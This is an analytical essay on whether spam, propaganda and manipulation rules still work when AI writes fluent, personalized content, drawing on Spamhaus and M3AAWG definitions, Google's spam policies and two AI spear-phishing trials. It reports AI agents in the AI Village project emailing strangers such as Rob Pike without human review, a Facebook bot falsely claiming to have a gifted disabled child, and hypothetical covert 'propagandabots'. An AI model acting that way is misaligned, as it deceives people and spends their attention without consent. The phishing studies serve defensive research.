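# Spam, Manipulation and Propaganda When the Content Is Well Made and Personalized

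## The question and the terms it needs

Email providers, search engines, forum moderators, legislators and AI companies maintain filters or written rules to keep out, limit or label spam, manipulation and propaganda. Many of these defences rely on signs of poor quality, such as misspelled words, remarks that ignore the subject, the same text on a thousand pages, and crude appeals to fear or greed. AI systems can now write fluent, relevant messages at very low cost and fit each one to its reader. Better content may get past a filter but be just as objectionable. It may also fall outside the wording of a rule, or remove whatever made the message objectionable. Which of these happens can differ between email, web search, online forums, political persuasion, advertising law, EU law, recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see in a feed) and the AI companies' own rules.

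The most cheerful answer comes from a 2010 web comic, *Constructive*, number 810 in Randall Munroe's xkcd series. A character has built a replacement for the captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. New users must rate other people's comments as constructive or not, then write comments for others to rate. A friend asks what will happen when spammers train their bots to write helpful and constructive comments. The inventor replies, with an expletive, that this would be mission accomplished. In the comic's hover text, someone starts to worry about people who couldn't join because they are too bad at writing constructive comments, then stops on realizing that keeping them out is also a benefit.

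The joke assumes that a forum wants helpful comments and does not care who posts them or why. The Week's *11 spam comments that look like drunk thesauruses* explained that real comment spammers mostly did not need anyone to click their links. They wanted the links on the page because Google would rank their site higher if many pages linked to it. Munroe does not address whether his reformed bots still leave links, which affects how good an outcome their helpful comments would be.

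Scott Alexander weighed the same prospect in "Mostly Skeptical Thoughts On The Chatbot Propaganda Apocalypse", a 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that there is less to worry about the worse chatbots are as friends, influencers and debate partners, and that better ones could do more good.

The essay also describes a much darker case of good content, which Alexander called the "Very Bad Scenario". In it, half of a person's online friends, accounts they have known and trusted for months or years, are secretly "propagandabots" run by some company or movement. Most of what these accounts post is really good. Occasionally, one mentions a grandmother who took a COVID vaccine and died at once, and the ordinary reasoning people use to work out what their friends believe goes wrong without their noticing.

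Alexander expected this to happen rarely or not at all, because people already screen out strangers who want to argue with them and platforms could demand payment or proof of humanity. He also thought that anyone who learned that a friend of a year was a chatbot run by Pepsi would never buy another can. He gave a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for more than a month who turned out, or strongly seemed, to be a chatbot. But he gave only a 45% chance that AI would still be unable to match his better blog posts by then, so his optimism did not depend on bots writing badly. Much of it depended on exposure, since the Pepsi scheme fails upon disclosure, which means telling the recipient who or what is behind a message and what it is for.

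Munroe's bots and Alexander's propagandists both post good comments. The propagandists also hide their sponsor and their aim, and improving their posts would not reveal either.

### Markers and defining conditions

For a long time, bloggers had little reason to distinguish bad comments from spam, since the two arrived together. In *The Commentaspamapocalypse Is Nigh!*, Ingebrigtsen (2024) reported about 50 spam comments a day across a couple of blogs. Akismet, a WordPress spam filter, missed one about every two months, or roughly one in 3,000. Ingebrigtsen attributed this to bots posting generic messages across millions of sites, without mentioning anything in the posts they were commenting on.

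A marker is a feature that usually accompanies a harm and so helps people spot it. Being generic is a marker of spam. A defining condition is what must be true for something to belong to the category at all. Being generic is a poor candidate for a defining condition of spam, because many sincere readers write comments like "great post, thanks". A common candidate is that the recipient never consented to the message.

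Ludwig Wittgenstein drew this distinction in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34. He observed that when someone asks how we know that something is so, we sometimes answer with "criteria" and sometimes with "symptoms". His example was angina, in the older sense of a throat infection. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who finds the bacillus in a patient's blood has found the criterion. A doctor who sees an inflamed throat has found a symptom, which experience has shown to coincide with the disease. A man with the bacillus has angina by definition, but the claim that everyone with an inflamed throat has angina is a hypothesis and could be false.

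Bad writing used to be a sign of spam for economic reasons. In *The future of comments is lies, I guess*, the programmer and longtime moderator aphyr described two old strategies. A spammer could send vast numbers of identical messages, which cost almost nothing but were easy to catch. Or a spammer could study one target and write something plausible, which got past filters more often but took so much work that it was worthwhile only for valuable targets. Mass spam was clumsy because tailoring each message took too much work. Language models removed most of that work, and bad writing began to be a less reliable sign of spam.

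Wittgenstein also observed that when people are asked which phenomenon is the criterion and which the symptom, they can often answer only by making an arbitrary decision. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever settling the matter, and they can easily come to define a word by what used to be a symptom. Rule-makers can do the same. A site that wants to stop unwanted advertising may write a rule against "repetitive or irrelevant comments", because unwanted advertising has always looked like that. The rule then defines unwanted advertising by its usual symptoms, so an advertiser who writes fresh, relevant comments complies with it.

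Other definitions leave quality out. In June 2024, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, used the word "slop" for "unwanted, unreviewed" AI-generated text. As *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* words his definition, an elegant paragraph can be slop if nobody asked for it or checked it.

### Words that meet new cases

Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language "open texture", an idea he first presented in his 1945 article "Verifiability", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after death. Ordinary use of the word "cat" doesn't settle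 whether this animal is one, because the question has never come up.

H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unsettled whether it covers an electric toy car, because the people who wrote the rule never weighed children's pleasure against the quiet of the park. Someone has to make that choice when the case arises, since it can't be settled by reading the word "vehicle" more closely.

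Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces open texture to Wittgenstein's work and objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily distinguish semantic points (about what words mean) from epistemic ones (about what we know). Moderators face both kinds of difficulty. A moderator who cannot tell whether a comment came from a person or a bot lacks a fact, and better detection would help. Another moderator knows everything about the comment, including who paid for it, but still cannot say whether the rule covers it, and better detection would not help with that.

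### Three outcomes

Detection failure occurs when content still belongs to the category but the usual markers no longer reveal it. In one comment that aphyr caught, the supposed writer said a photograph reminded them of their first attempt at macro photography, recalled spending an hour trying to get a clear shot of a red flower in the backyard, and then recommended a computer game. aphyr believed a language model had invented the hour in the backyard. The comment was as much a disguised advertisement as older ones, but it looked like a reply. Literary magazines that accept only human work have a similar difficulty, because a machine-written story breaks their rule however good it is. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in 2023 under a flood of machine-written stories and later reopened. Its editors said they had an adequate way to tell those stories from human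 ones, but Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that nobody knows how long or how well it will continue to work.

In a definition failure, the content no longer meets the written definition, though the reason for the rule may still apply. Suppose a blog forbids posting the same comment on more than one page, and an advertiser has a model write a new comment for every page. The owner made the rule to keep advertising out, but none of these comments breaks it. Open texture can cause such failures, and so can writing a marker into the definition, as this owner did. The rule in this case is clear, but it allows what the owner wanted to prevent. A more accurate filter would not help, because each comment is in fact new.

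Loss of the wrong means that the improvement removes everything that made the content objectionable as spam, manipulation or propaganda. Suppose someone on a programming forum asks how to fix an error, and a bot openly labelled as one posts the correct fix, with no link and nothing to sell. If the forum banned bots only because their answers were useless, that reason doesn't apply to this bot. Munroe's inventor assumes that every constructive comment is like this.

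Some forums, however, exist for sharing personal experience rather than collecting correct answers. Willison criticised an experiment in which Facebook let an AI bot reply in a group when a question had gone an hour without a response. In one education group, the bot wrote that it had a child who was "2e" (twice exceptional, meaning gifted and also disabled) and in New York City's programme for gifted pupils. The reply suited the group very well, but it was false, and more convincing prose would have made it worse. People who ask other parents for their experience want an answer from a parent.

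Definition failure and loss of the wrong can look the same, because in both cases the content falls outside the rule. Telling them apart requires a view of the rule's purpose, and people who agree on every fact about a message may still disagree about that purpose.

### Better content and closer fit

Content can get "better" in two ways, which often occur together. It can improve in quality, becoming clearer, more accurate or more useful to anyone who reads it. It can also become more personalized, which here means fitted more closely to one recipient by using information about that person.

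Good writing and personalization can occur separately, and did so long before language models. Gordon (2010) described a marketing comment that struck him as almost relevant to the post it appeared under. The comment was well constructed, but a human had written it and only the targeting was algorithmic. It was not personalized, because it was matched to the page and its topic and used nothing about an individual reader. The flower comment that aphyr caught is similar. A scam email in broken English that gives the recipient's employer and last purchase is personalized but badly written.

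Quality removes bad spelling as a sign of spam, while fit removes the sense that a message could have gone to anyone, which people rely on more than they may realise. Alexander recalled a woman who messaged him on Facebook saying she wanted to be his friend. He was about to block her as obvious spam when she added that she had read his blog. He supposed that a spambot couldn't have done this, and they had a good conversation. If chatbots improved, he expected to block more people like her, whatever they said about his blog, so the difficulty of detecting spam would also harm sincere strangers.

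Fit also raises objections that quality does not. To personalize a message, the sender needs information about the recipient, who may not have agreed to that use of it, and the sender can use it to find the recipient's weak points. Alexander saw little danger in propaganda tailored to broad audiences such as parents or the elderly, because human writers already supply it and each further version adds less. He took more seriously a milder version of his propagandabots, a friendly chatbot that answers one person's objections and targets the points where that person is least certain. Whether such targeting is manipulation, meaning influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, depends on which account of manipulation is right. Rational persuasion works by evidence and argument that the recipient can examine and reject, so a bot that answers a person's real doubts with good evidence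 might count as rational persuasion.

Content can look well made without being so. One example aphyr collected is a bot's summary of aphyr's own technical report on an Amazon database service. The summary read plausibly but was wrong, because it missed the fault that the report described and supplied a different one. Text like this is still careless even though it no longer looks careless, so it isn't evidence about what happens when content really improves.

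### The test

Well-made messages often differ from poor ones in more than quality. A company that pays for good writing may also give its real name and ask permission before it sends anything, so people may find its messages less offensive for reasons other than the writing. We can test the effect of quality by keeping the sender, the purpose and the recipient's consent fixed, improving the content, and checking which of the three outcomes follows. The improved message must be more accurate and useful as well as smoother. It helps to improve quality first and fit to the recipient afterwards, because the two changes can have different outcomes.

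When we apply the test to the comic, we find that the joke leaves out what the bots' owners and the forum want. If the owners want only to be useful, and the forum wants only useful comments, there is no longer a wrong. If the owners still want to plant links, their purpose hasn't changed even though the comments are better, and the forum has failed to detect the spam.

How a rule applies to Alexander's propagandabots depends on whether it examines single posts or whole accounts. Most of their posts are what they appear to be, good posts about some shared interest, so a rule that judges single messages does not cover them. But every good post also helps the account build the trust that the occasional planted story will rely on. If the rule bans accounts that conceal a sponsor, the bot breaks it however well it writes, and the difficulty is finding the bot. Social networks already look beyond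 the text for this reason. According to aphyr, they check the reputation of internet addresses, fingerprint the software that visitors use and look for statistical correlations across accounts, methods that are hard to apply to email or an independent blog.

In December 2010 a reader, Thomas Westgard, predicted in a comment on Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* (2010) that once spam is interesting enough and accurately targeted, people will stop calling it spam and start calling it an "information service". Westgard imagined better content and better targeting but did not mention permission. His prediction is correct if spam is defined as dull or irrelevant mail, but if it is defined as mail the recipient never agreed to receive, such a message is still spam, though the recipient may be slower to notice.

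## Junk email and phishing

The text of an email doesn't show whether the recipient agreed to receive it. A sender may email identical copies of a newsletter to one person who subscribed and another whose address the sender bought. So if spam is mail that people never agreed to receive, a filter that analyzes the text has to identify it by features that are common in spam, and for many years word choice was one of the best.

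### Filtering by words

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham wrote that he first spent about six months writing rules by hand to filter spam. A rule that only looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent emails marked as spam). The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and when he tightened the rules they caught more innocent mail, which he considered far worse than letting spam through.

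Graham then had a program count words in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. It scored each word by the probability that a message containing it was spam. The score was roughly the word's frequency in the spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in the two collections. Graham counted every appearance in a legitimate message twice to make legitimate mail less likely to be marked as spam. He kept all scores between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to any word that appeared in neither collection.

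When a new message arrived, the program picked out the fifteen words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

Each p is the score of one word, and P is the probability that the whole message is spam. The formula treats the words as independent evidence and starts from even odds that the message is spam. Graham's program classified a message as spam if P was above 0.9.

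Suppose a sales email has only three telling words, with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2. The scores multiply to about 0.196, and subtracting each from 1 gives 0.01, 0.01 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.00008. P is 0.196 divided by the sum of the two products, or about 0.9996, so the message goes to the spam folder. The company then rewrites the same offer in everyday language, and the three most telling words now score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The two products are 0.024 and 0.336, so P is 0.024 divided by 0.36, or about 0.07, and the message reaches the inbox. The filter has failed to detect spam, because the same company sent the offer to the same person, who still hasn't agreed to receive it.

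Graham expected spammers to try this but to struggle. They would have to make their mail indistinguishable from each recipient's ordinary mail, but spam is mostly sales pitches, which few people's ordinary mail resembles. He guessed that future spam would shrink to a bland line inviting the reader to look at a link, with so little sales pitch left that many spammers would go out of business.

Graham also wanted each user's filter to be trained on that user's own mail. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in his spam, so it worked almost like a password for writing to him. One spam message got through because it happened to be full of words from his real correspondence, such as "perl", "python" and the name of his good friend Morris. Graham took some comfort in this, since the message would probably not have got past the filter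 of anyone who lacked his specialism and a friend of that name. But a spammer who gives a language model a few details about the recipient can produce mail in that person's usual vocabulary without relying on chance.

Graham's program also read the headers, the lines that record a message's route, and he guessed that spammers would find these even harder to disguise than the text. Mailbox providers still rely heavily on this kind of evidence. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Yahoo. Its *Sender Best Common Practices* (2026) describes how providers weigh the sender's volume of mail and the complaints it attracts. They also weigh the age and history of the sender's domain, and a new domain lacks a good history even if its messages are polished.

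### How much spam AI writes

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) examines unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated that by the last month AI had written at least 51% of the spam in their data. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the figure was 14%.

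The researchers could not look up whether a person or an AI had written each email, so they used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. They assumed that people had written nearly all the earlier emails, and estimated a detector's false alarm rate from how many of those it labelled as AI-written. They then ran the detector on the later emails.

This method depends on human writing not having changed much since 2022 in ways that confuse the detector. The sample came from one company, Barracuda, and contained only mail it had already identified as bad, so spam that Barracuda missed is not included. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The estimate is the share of messages written by AI and does not measure how many readers those messages fooled.

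In the study, the AI-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer of the grammatical errors that are a familiar sign of spam, but they conveyed about the same sense of urgency, another familiar sign. Some were rewordings of a single message, apparently to test which version got past filters and drew the most clicks. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

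Rewording also removes repetition, which filters can detect in a message without analyzing its meaning. AkiraBot, a spamming program that researchers at the security company SentinelOne described in 2025, used a language model to write a separate message for each website it contacted. Repetition is also part of the best-known definition of spam.

### Consent and sameness

Spamhaus publishes lists of spam senders that email providers use to block mail, and says its main list protects more than three billion people. It defines spam as "about consent, not content", so an advert, a scam and an offer of a free lunch are all spam if they are unsolicited and sent in bulk. Under this definition, improving the writing doesn't stop a message from being spam.

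Spamhaus defines spam as "Unsolicited Bulk Email", and a message has to be both unsolicited and bulk. It is unsolicited if the recipient has not given verifiable permission. A more technical version adds that the permission must be deliberate, explicit and still revocable. Better content does not make a message solicited, because even a recipient who is delighted with it did not give permission beforehand.

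A message is bulk if it belongs to a larger collection of messages that all have "substantively identical content". This condition concerns how similar the messages are, not what they are about. The messages only have to match in substance, so if a model words one offer in ten thousand ways, the mail is still bulk.

A company that sells accounting software could have a model read the published accounts of ten thousand firms and write to each finance director about a particular weakness in that firm's accounts, suggesting a remedy. The messages would have a common purpose, but one might be about late invoices and another about currency losses, so it would be hard to call them substantively identical.

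The technical version replaces "bulk" with the condition that the recipient's "personal identity and context" are irrelevant because the message applies equally well to many other people. The letter about late invoices does not meet this condition either, since it would make little sense to any other firm. The recipient's identity is arguably irrelevant to the campaign, because the program would have written to any firm with published accounts, but the condition concerns whether the message itself would suit other recipients.

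Spamhaus has a good reason for requiring a second condition besides a lack of permission. It counts unsolicited email as normal in itself, and gives first-contact, job and sales enquiries as examples. Without the second condition, a student who wrote to a professor about a research post would be a spammer. Identical content used to distinguish the mass mailer from the student fairly well, because nobody could tailor ten thousand letters by hand. This sign of mass mailing became part of the definition. The definition now fails because it excludes the software company's letters, which ten thousand finance directors did not ask for and which come from a sender that writes to everyone it can find.

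### Cold email

The industry encountered this problem in cold email, which is unsolicited mail to someone with whom the sender has no prior relationship, usually for business. In 2025 Spamhaus said that cold email as companies now practise it is spam. It had seen senders build address lists using data scraped from LinkedIn and similar sites, then use language models to vary the wording of one basic message and generate personalized content. They sent the results from large sets of throwaway domains through respectable services such as Microsoft Outlook.

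Spamhaus accepted that two strangers can exchange a legitimate one-to-one message, but objected to mail that is automated and sent at scale. That test suits the accounting letters better than sameness does, since a program wrote and sent all ten thousand. Yet in the same article Spamhaus repeated the old definition, including the words "substantively identical", and said that cold email meets it because there is no consent, no commercial relationship and "often" some form of bulk delivery. Spamhaus also complained that the messages it saw were highly irrelevant and built from the same templates. Those complaints fit the cold email of 2025 but not the accounting letters, so Spamhaus condemned well-tailored mail without changing the definition to cover it.

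M3AAWG's *Position on Cold Email*, published in November 2025, defines a cold email as an unsolicited message from an otherwise legitimate, identifiable sender who wants a sale, a business relationship or some other professional benefit from a person with no prior connection to the sender. The definition doesn't require the messages to be alike. The position focuses on deceptive cold email, which a passage quoted by Spam Resource (2025) describes as messages that "mimic legitimate one-to-one outreach". Personalization is therefore part of the offence rather than an excuse for it, because a message that seems to have been written by a person for one recipient misleads the reader if a program wrote thousands like it.

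A rule against mimicry also has a gap, because a sender can admit the automation. If the accounting letter begins by saying that software wrote it and is writing to ten thousand other firms, it no longer mimics anything. M3AAWG's 2026 guidance for senders closes this gap by calling cold email abusive and defining it without mentioning deception, bulk or identical wording. The guidance also makes the recipient's explicit consent the primary rule for sending mail, and says that what matters is the recipient's preferences and expectations, whatever the law allows.

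Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains that the CAN-SPAM Act in the United States does not require prior consent for marketing email. Senders must avoid deceptive headers and subject lines, identify the message as advertising and let people opt out. An honest version of the accounting letter with an opt-out link could meet these conditions and still be abusive by M3AAWG's standard.

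M3AAWG's wording now has the opposite weakness of covering too much. An illustrator who writes one careful email to one publisher, hoping for work, has sent an unsolicited message that tries to create a business relationship. M3AAWG wrote the guidance for companies that send mail in volume and probably did not have her in mind, but its definition includes her email, which Spamhaus would call a normal enquiry. Spam Resource, whose author dislikes cold email and gets a lot of it, conceded that the first email between any two people is always cold in a way.

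Recipients seem to have less trouble classifying the borderline cases. In Word to the Wise's *The Economics of Cold Outreach* (2024), an email consultant describes sales teams baffled by their domains' bad reputation, and explains that most people who receive cold outreach think it is spam and report it. Senders can't easily escape notice by sending fewer emails, because, as Spam Resource points out, a few complaints make up a high percentage of a small mailing. One complaint about forty emails is a rate of 2.5%. Complaints come closer than word scores to measuring what recipients want, though a reader who mistakes a machine-written email for a personal one may never complain.

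### Thank-you notes from AI agents

All of these rules assume that the sender wants something from the recipient. In December 2025, AI agents in a project called AI Village sent strangers courteous emails that asked for nothing. Sage, the non-profit that runs the project, gives AI models their own computers and email accounts and publishes what they do. On 22 December the organisers told the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one, according to the project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

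On Christmas Day an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a software engineer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. The message thanked him for both, praised two text editors he had designed and mentioned his books with Brian Kernighan. It included the model's name, the project's web address and a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Pike responded on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

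Another AI model wrote the project's account of the week, and the page warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The account opens by reporting "hundreds" of emails, but its running totals reach only 157 acts of kindness, and it is unclear whether these belong to one agent or to all of them. It does not mention Pike. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) is better evidence, because its author, Simon Willison, downloaded the project's raw logs and reconstructed the sequence. In those logs, the agent recorded emails to three well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Pike, within half an hour. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, also reported Pike's reaction, but relied on Willison for where the email came from.

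According to the machine-written account, van Rossum replied "Stop", and another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people is not a kindness. Willison's article doesn't cover these replies, but its logs confirm the email to van Rossum. The same account mentions a warm reply from a woman with a chair-caning business. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, told Willison that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

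Of the definitions so far, the email to Pike fits only the simplest, that spam is mail the recipient did not agree to receive. It does not meet Spamhaus's second condition, because it was tailored to him and would have suited nobody else. It was not a cold email in M3AAWG's sense, because it sought no business. It also didn't pretend to come from a person.

Lack of consent can't fully explain the anger, because a human admirer's letter would also have been unsolicited, and most people are glad to get one. Part of Pike's complaint was about AI in general, including the money and equipment it consumes. Willison thought that a thank-you note from an AI system could not feel meaningful. People welcome a letter of thanks largely because it shows that someone cared enough to write it, and a letter from an agent working through a list of famous programmers doesn't show that, however well worded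 it is.

Willison objected to the project's agents writing to real people without any human review, because he thinks a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. The project had already disclosed that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn, and that most of them contained errors or made-up information. Willison replied that mistakes were to be expected and were not the problem.

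### The cost of attention

Binksmith expected the emails to have wasted very little time, and for this episode he was probably right. If all 157 acts were emails and each took 30 seconds to read, reading them took about 79 minutes in total. The total grows when many senders do the same thing.

Reading one million messages for 30 seconds each takes about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. In 2002, Graham estimated that deleting a million spams at one second each would take about five working weeks. (A million seconds is about 278 hours, closer to seven weeks of 40 hours.) His figure is lower largely because people can delete a crude advert at a glance, but have to read a fluent letter about their own work before they know that they don't want it.

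Some recipients will be glad to get a good message, and their benefit has to be weighed against the time the others lose. If one recipient in a hundred is interested, the other ninety-nine spend about 50 minutes in total finding out that they aren't. The message does more good than harm only if it is worth more than that to the interested recipient, as a well-targeted offer might be. Even then, the benefit goes to one recipient while the others lose time, and the sender bears none of that loss.

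Better targeting could raise the share of interested recipients until most people are pleased with most of the messages they get. That would remove much of the waste, and it is the best case for saying that improvement can cure spam. But the messages could still take too much time in total. If a hundred companies each send someone one relevant message a day, and each message takes half a minute to read, that person spends 50 minutes a day reading them, even though every sender could truthfully say that its own message was worth reading. Asking for permission first lets the recipient set the total, which no sender can do by improving a single email.

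### Phishing

Phishing is fraud by message in which the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer's IT department, to get a password, a payment, or a click on a harmful link. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Better writing makes the pose more convincing, but the message is still phishing because it still tries to cheat the reader. Unlike a cold email, which can become so useful that some recipients are grateful for it, a phishing email does more harm as it improves because it cheats more people.

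Some fraudsters nevertheless made money from messages that hardly anyone could believe. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) offers an explanation for emails that promise a share of a West African fortune. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) identifies dealing with the people who answer the first email as the largest cost in such a scheme. Some of them realise what is going on after a while and drop out without paying. They are the scammer's false positives, people he has spent time on for nothing.

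An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer avoids most conversations with people who would never pay. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can be profitable, assuming each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Income | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $25 to handle | −$5,000 | $14,750 |
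| Profit if each reply costs $0.10 to handle | $19,900 | $15,995 |

If each reply costs the scammer $25 to pursue, sending the absurd email finds him two fewer victims but earns him a profit instead of a loss. Choosing targets well matters so much because victims are rare. Herley calculated that if the share of people worth attacking falls to a tenth, the number of victims the scammer finds can fall to a thousandth, because he must be much more selective to stay profitable.

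The last row goes beyond Herley's paper. If a chatbot handles the replies for a few cents, conversations with people who will never pay hardly matter, and the plausible email earns more. In this model, scammers told absurd stories to save labour, and they lose their reason to do so once the labour is cheap. People who learned to recognise fraud by its silliness were relying on a sign that depended on the scammers' costs. The model suits schemes that involve a long correspondence better than emails that only need the recipient to type a password once.

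Two trials measured how well AI-written spear phishing works on people. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email on 101 participants. Its results had already appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The table gives the share of people who clicked on the link.

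| Type of email | Trial with 101 people | Trial with about 7,700 people |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% (an arbitrary phishing email) | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by human writers | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

In the smaller trial, AI did as well as human experts, and both did more than four times as well as the generic email. The 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so one person's click changes a group's result by about four percentage points, and the difference between click rates of 54% and 56% is too small to be meaningful. The trial also could not show whether the tailored emails worked because they were better written or because they suited the recipient.

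The larger trial makes it possible to separate the effects of AI authorship and tailoring. Generic emails did about equally well whether people or AI had written them, but tailoring by AI raised the click rate to nearly three times the generic level. Some of that increase may come from differences between recipients, because only people with public information about them could get a tailored email. When Czybik and colleagues grouped recipients by how much public information was available about them, generic emails got click rates of up to 7.6% in some groups. The people with the most public information were the least likely to click on the AI's emails.

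Human writers still did much better than AI in this trial, although they wrote to only 100 people and took nearly 12 hours. The AI emails cost about three cents each. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that they could run on their own machines, and regarded 10.0% as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with better ones. The university also trained its staff regularly to spot phishing, so people elsewhere might click more often.

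The university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails in the experiment. Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as a detector. It classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and marked no legitimate email as phishing. The two figures come from different sets of emails, and a few hundred messages are too few to show how often a detector would be wrong on the millions that a provider handles each day. But the 2024 preprint describes the task as detecting an email's intention, which is much closer to what defines phishing than spelling is. An intention to cheat is often visible in the message, for example in a request that the supposed sender would have no reason to make. But nothing in the text shows that permission is missing, so the same model could not tell from the accounting letter whether the finance director had asked for it.

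## Search spam and mass-produced pages

Lack of consent defines junk email but does little to define search spam, because people who search the web are asking for pages. Google looks instead at what the site's owner is trying to do. Its spam policies define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into showing content prominently. One practice on the list, "scaled content abuse", also depends partly on the content having little value, which raises the question of how the rule applies when mass-produced pages become useful.

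### From automatic text to scaled content

Until March 2024, Google's spam rule concerned "automatically-generated content". Google explained in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) that it had long treated automation as spam only if the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. But mass production had become more sophisticated, and Google couldn't always tell whether a poor page was made purely by a machine. The new rule applies to content "no matter how it's created", so pages written by freelancers can break it just as pages written by a language model can.

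The next change concerned AI Overviews, the answers Google composes from web pages and shows at the top of its search results. According to PPC Land (2026), marketers had noticed by May 2025 that a company could publish an article naming itself the best in its field and AI Overviews would repeat the claim. Google's *Latest documentation updates* records that in May 2026 the company clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers. Its general definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". The definition of scaled content abuse still mentions only search rankings, so only the general definition covers pages mass-produced purely to influence AI answers.

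### Purpose and value

Google defines scaled content abuse as producing many pages mainly for "manipulating search rankings and not helping users". It adds that the practice "typically" involves large amounts of unoriginal content with "little to no value to users". Under a strict reading of "typically", low value is a common sign of the abuse, but the purpose of the pages is the defining condition.

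Google's examples suggest otherwise. Four of the five describe content that adds little value or makes little sense. The fifth, creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation, doesn't mention value. The phrase "not helping users" is also ambiguous, since it could describe the owner's intent or the pages' effect.

Google separates a page's purpose from its value more clearly in its rule on site reputation, which covers outside content placed on a well-known site to benefit from that site's search ranking. In 2024, Google described such pages as providing little to no value. The current rule omits that description and applies to content placed there mainly because of the host site's ranking signals, so a useful page can break it.

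### Four pages

Four websites could each have thousands of pages about dishwasher error codes, all written by a language model, and still differ in how useful they are and in what their owners want.

| | Made only to rank | Made to help |
|---|---|---|
| **Useless** | An advertising company pads out "this code means a fault" to 800 words. | A retired repairman publishes pages in good faith, but they only repeat the manuals. |
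| **Useful** | An advertising company buys repair records and reports which part usually failed and what the repair cost. | A retired repairman does the same with his own records. |

The padded pages are spam on any reading. The repairman's useful pages are not, even though a machine wrote every word.

The repairman's useless pages are harder to classify. He isn't trying to manipulate anything, so they fall outside Google's opening definition, but they exactly match its first example, using AI to generate many pages "without adding value for users". Google also employs human quality raters to grade sample pages. It uses the grades to measure and improve its search engine, but they don't change any page's ranking. The *General Guidelines* (2025) for these raters require the grade "Lowest" for mass-produced pages with no original content or added value. Raters see the pages and not the repairman's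 intentions, so his pages would get the same grade as those of the company that padded its text.

A useful page made only to rank is the hardest case. The advertising company chose dishwashers because people search for them, and it doesn't care whether anyone's dishwasher gets fixed. Wanting to rank can't be enough to make the company a spammer, because Google advises sites on how to do well in search. Its guide to AI search features recommends "valuable, unique, non-commodity content" (Google, 2026), which is what the company has produced.

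Whether the company has broken the rule depends on what "manipulating" means. If it means getting a page ranked higher than it deserves, ranking a page where it deserves to be isn't manipulation, and the definition depends on the page's value after all. If it means any attempt to influence rankings, the company has broken the rule, along with much of the commercial web.

The raters' instructions are clearer. A page must get the lowest grade if it exists to benefit its owner with "very little or no attempt to benefit website visitors". The company wanted only money, but it tried to benefit visitors because it hoped this would help its pages rank. Raters must also give the lowest grade to copied or AI-generated content that shows little effort, little originality and little added value, but the repair records are original and add value. A rater would therefore have no reason to treat these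 pages as spam.

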